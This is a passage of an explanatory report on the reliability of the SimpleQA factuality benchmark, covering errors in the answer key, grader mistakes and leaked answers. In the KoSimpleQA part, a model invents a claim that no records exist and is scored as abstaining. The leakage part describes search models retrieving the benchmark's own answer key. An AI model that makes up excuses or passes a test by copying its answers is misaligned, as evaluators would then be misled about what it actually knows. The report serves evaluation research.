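The group also tried a simple version of the repetition test, asking each question only twice and replacing the answer with "I don't know" if the two responses disagreed. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, reports that this reduced wrong answers but also lost some correct ones. The method raised the models' scores when the prompt stated the scoring rule and lowered them when the prompt contained only the question. A developer judged on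 accuracy alone would therefore have reason not to use it, even though it reduces hallucination.

Moon's own experiments show that a model may decline more often without following the threshold. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA and a similar set called PopQA. At a 75% threshold, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. These models are much weaker than the four in the *Nature* paper, which did respond to the threshold, but the result is a reason not to treat a high refusal rate as good judgement.

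In August 2026, by contrast, Epoch AI instructed models to guess on Google's cleaned set. It told them that an uncertain guess is "far more useful to me" than "I don't know", and asked for a single best guess. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch chose the wording after trying nine instructions, as well as the bare question, on 12 models. Epoch also dropped its earlier scores and now reports the percentage correct instead of the F-score. The two metrics are identical when a model attempts every question, so the change of metric matters little now that models almost never decline.

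Epoch and Kalai's group both put the rule in the prompt, and Epoch's rule is close to the one Kalai and colleagues suggested for a threshold of zero. Epoch measures how many facts a model can produce when it has no reason to withhold an answer, while Kalai's group measures whether a model withholds an answer when it is likely to be wrong.

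## How accurate the answer key and the grader are

A model can give a true answer on SimpleQA and still get no credit, either because the reference answer is wrong or because the grader misjudges the model's answer. OpenAI checked for both problems before the release, estimating that about 3% of the questions were faulty and finding few grading mistakes. Later work suggests that the 3% estimate is probably somewhat low, and that the grader misgrades some numerical answers and vague refusals.

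### The 1,000-question check

Once the dataset was final, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The grader compared these answers with the reference answers and accepted 944. Wei and colleagues then went through the other 56 by hand.

| Why the grader marked the answer wrong | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader made a mistake | 15 |
| The trainer's answer was incomplete, such as a year without the month | 7 |
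| The trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or the reference answer had a real fault | 28 |

Only the 28 real faults count against the dataset. They make up 2.8% of the sample, which OpenAI rounds to 3%.

Some of these questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. A few had more than one correct answer. The Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015, so if the key has only one of those years, the grader will reject the other.

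Based on 28 faulty questions in a random sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty questions is about 1.9% to 4.0%, or roughly 80 to 175 questions in the full set. If the true share were 1.9%, a sample of this size would contain 28 or more faulty questions only about one time in 40, and if it were 4.0%, the sample would contain 28 or fewer about as rarely.

Faults on this scale hardly matter when comparing a model that scores 38% with one that scores 43%. They matter much more for models with web search, which score close to 100%, because faulty questions could account for all of a one-point difference between two of them.

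### Why 94.4% is not a human score

The third trainer cited sources, so the 94.4% measures how often one person with web access agreed with two others who also had it, not how well people answer from memory. A leaderboard by Steel.dev nevertheless lists a human score of about 94% for SimpleQA. It also lists a top model score of about 97%, for OpenAI's o3, which probably doesn't measure memory either, since o3 scores about 49% without search.

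Wei and colleagues don't report how well people answer the questions from memory. People would surely score very low, since few know whom Bernard Comrie married or when Tipacoque was founded.

The 94.4% figure understates how often the trainer agreed with the reference answers, because the grader wrongly marked 15 of the trainer's answers as incorrect. With those grades corrected, the trainer matched the reference answer on 95.9% of all the questions and on 98.7% of the 972 with no known fault.

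### What the check could miss

Wei and colleagues say that their 3% estimate assumes the grader never accepted a wrong answer. They read the 56 answers it rejected but don't describe a similar check of the 944 it accepted. A 1% error rate among those 944 would mean about nine wrongly accepted answers. If about two thirds of them came from real faults, as 28 of the 41 genuine disagreements did, the estimate would rise from 2.8% to 3.4%.

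Ambiguous questions are a bigger concern, because the check reveals them only when the third trainer settles on a different answer. If the key gives 2014 for Lennon's car and the third trainer finds a page about the 2014 exhibition, the answers match and the fault stays hidden. This is quite likely, because two trainers had already settled on the key's answer, so it was probably the easiest to find. If the check exposed only half of the faulty questions, their true share would be 5.6%.

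The check also can't catch an error that all three trainers took from the same source, such as a Wikipedia article that gives the wrong founding year for a town.

For these reasons, 3% is closer to a lower bound than a best guess. But a model doesn't always lose the point on a faulty question. A model that learned the wrong founding year from the same article will give the answer in the key.

### Why hard questions attract wrong answers

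The difficulty rule favoured questions with wrong reference answers, since a model's true answer then counted as a mistake. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for this effect:

share of wrong answers after filtering = share before × (share of wrongly answered items that pass ÷ share of all items that pass)

Suppose 5% of the trainers' draft answers were wrong and the models were right 90% of the time. About 34% of the questions with correct draft answers would pass, along with nearly all of those with wrong ones. About 38% of all questions would pass, and the share with wrong answers would rise from 5% to about 13%.

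The accuracy of the key depends heavily on the two trainers not making the same mistakes. To illustrate with invented rates, if the second trainer confirmed 95% of the correct answers and repeated 10% of the wrong ones, the share of wrong answers would fall from 13% to 1.6%. If the second trainer instead repeated half of the wrong answers, perhaps because both trainers used the same page, the share would fall only to 7.5%.

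Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, and by the newer relabelling 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, 28% of the original labels were wrong, and among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% were. SimpleQA's rule is closer to the one-classifier case, because it required at least one of four responses to be wrong, not all of them.

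Human checking after the filter may undo much of the damage. The builders of ImageNet-A, another image test, first kept pictures that a classifier got wrong and then had people select the clear ones. Guo estimates that 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. There is less evidence for text, although *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) warns that its method of selecting hard questions may raise the share of errors.

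### Google's review of the sources

Google's researchers checked the answers more broadly for *SimpleQA Verified*. After removing overlapping questions and rebalancing the set, they compared the reference answers to the remaining 1,218 questions with their original sources and with answers from several models that could search the web.

The researchers removed non-numeric questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported more than one answer, and corrected other non-numeric questions where they could. For numeric questions, they required the sources to agree with the reference answer to within 5%.

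| Step | Questions removed | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | – | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Review of non-numeric answers | 101 (8.3%) | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Review of numeric answers | 44 (3.9%) | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Adding acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keeping the hardest 1,000 | 73 (6.8%) | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The 3.9% figure understates how often numeric questions failed the review, because most of the 1,117 questions at that stage were not numeric. The researchers later sorted 201 numeric questions by how much error to allow. If those were all the numeric questions left, about 245 had entered the review and 18% failed.

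In total, the review removed 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 11.9%. This is about four times OpenAI's 3%, but the figures measure different things. Google's researchers removed questions whose sources conflicted, even if the reference answer might have been right. They had also repeatedly favoured questions that three leading models got wrong, which tends to raise the share of wrong reference answers for the reason Guo describes. OpenAI's 3% came from a random sample of the whole set.

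Still, the review is some evidence that 3% is too low. The 145 questions alone make up 3.4% of the original 4,326. If all of them were faulty by OpenAI's standard, the 3% estimate would be too low even if the other 3,108 questions had no faults. It is implausible that none of the 3,108 were faulty, because the researchers had dropped many of them for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For instance, they removed 809 because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies use their sites.

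The review raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.5 points, and accepting a range of numbers added another 1.9. Choosing the hardest 1,000 questions then removed most of that gain. The model's final score of 55.6 is therefore almost the same as its 55.1 on the original set, even though the cleaned test has fewer faults and harder questions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the test that Google had edited, which is a reason for some caution. But it had also led on the original questions, and its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points to 3.3 on the edited test. Even a large number of wrong labels need not change a ranking much. Guo reports that 32% of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, an image classification test, have no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring models on corrected labels moved those in the top ten by at most two places.

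### How reliable the grader is

Wei and colleagues read 100 responses that the grader had marked correct, 100 marked incorrect and 100 marked not attempted, and disagreed with two of the 300 grades. OpenAI did not formally study the grader.

This result is compatible with the 1,000-question check, even though 15 of the grader's 56 rejections in that check were mistakes. The third trainer gave about 959 answers that matched the key, and the grader wrongly rejected 1.6% of them. Those 15 made up a large share of the rejections only because the trainer was so rarely wrong. At the same error rate, GPT-4o, which was right on about 38% of the questions, would lose only about 0.6 points, and a model with search that got 97% right would lose about 1.5 points.

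The grading prompt also breaks its own rule on significant figures. In one example, the reference answer for the height of Jason Wei, the paper's first author, is 1.73 m, but "1.75" counts as correct. This was probably a slip, since the example is meant to show that a response can leave out the unit. It still gives the grader conflicting guidance on numerical answers, which make up 15% of the set.

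To find weaknesses like this, Google's researchers had OpenAI's grader mark each of a range of model responses ten times, at a setting that made its output unusually random. They then read the responses whose grades varied most. These included:

- a correct answer with extra detail, such as the right governor of Assam plus the dates of his whole term;
- an approximate number, such as 180 stars an hour where the key says astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200;
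- a claim that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find;
- a vague reply, such as one saying that a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department for "a very long time".

Because the researchers were looking for difficult cases, the exercise doesn't show how often the grader makes mistakes in normal use.

They revised the prompt so that the grader is instructed to judge only the part of a response that answers the question, and they added more examples of refusals. They also added an acceptable range to many numeric answers. Small counts must still be exact, but most other numbers have a margin of about 1%, or about 5% if they are very large.

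The reference answer for Edinburgh Castle's visitor count in 2018 is 2,111,578. With OpenAI's prompt, the grader rejected a response that was 46 visitors off. The new range accepts that response, but it also accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, even though the question asks for the exact number.

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) found that the grader gave "not attempted" too freely in *KoSimpleQA*, a Korean test modelled on SimpleQA. When asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award (the soprano Sumi Jo), one model replied that there were no clear records. The grader treated this as a refusal, although the model had invented the reason. The grader also gave "not attempted" to some irrelevant answers and to gibberish.

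Ko and colleagues added rules to count such responses as incorrect. On one model's responses, the grader's agreement with human experts about which were incorrect and which were not attempted rose from 75.3% to 97.6%. The result may not apply to English or to models that refuse more plainly, but it casts some doubt on high refusal rates.

Grading errors affect some metrics more than others. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3% of SimpleQA's questions. If a tenth of those refusals should have counted as incorrect, its F-score would fall only from 8.2 to 7.7, but its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer would fall from −14.5 to −22.0.

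Results can also depend on which model grades the answers. The UK government's version of the test, described on Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* page, lets users choose the grader, with GPT-4o listed to match OpenAI's set-up and GPT-4.1 to match Google's. If the user chooses neither, the tested model grades its own answers, which is risky for a weak model. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, GPT-5 Nano scored 11.0% on the cleaned set, close to the 10.2% Google's researchers had reported.

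### Leaked questions

Even with a perfect answer key and a perfect grader, a model can score higher if its training data includes the published answers. A model that would otherwise score 40% would score 46% if it had memorised a tenth of the answers.

Copies of the questions and answers are easy to find. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search-based models on SimpleQA and checked which pages they retrieved. Each model retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, for between 43 and 52 of the 4,326 questions. Two of the three models answered all of those questions correctly, about 7 percentage points better than on the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. This leakage happened during search, but a page that a search engine can find may also end up in training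 data.

On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI suspects leakage for one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, but this doesn't show that leakage explains other models' gains. Google's cleaned set offers little protection against leakage because its 1,000 questions come from the set that OpenAI had already made public. Epoch blocks bots from the site where it shows the questions alongside models' answers, which at least avoids giving them another copy to collect.

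Faulty questions could help show whether a model has memorised the answer key. If a question has two right answers and the key contains only one, models that know the subject should sometimes give the other. If a model almost always gives the key's answer across many such questions, it has probably seen the key. The evidence would be weaker for questions where the key's answer also appears on Wikipedia, because the model could have learned it there.
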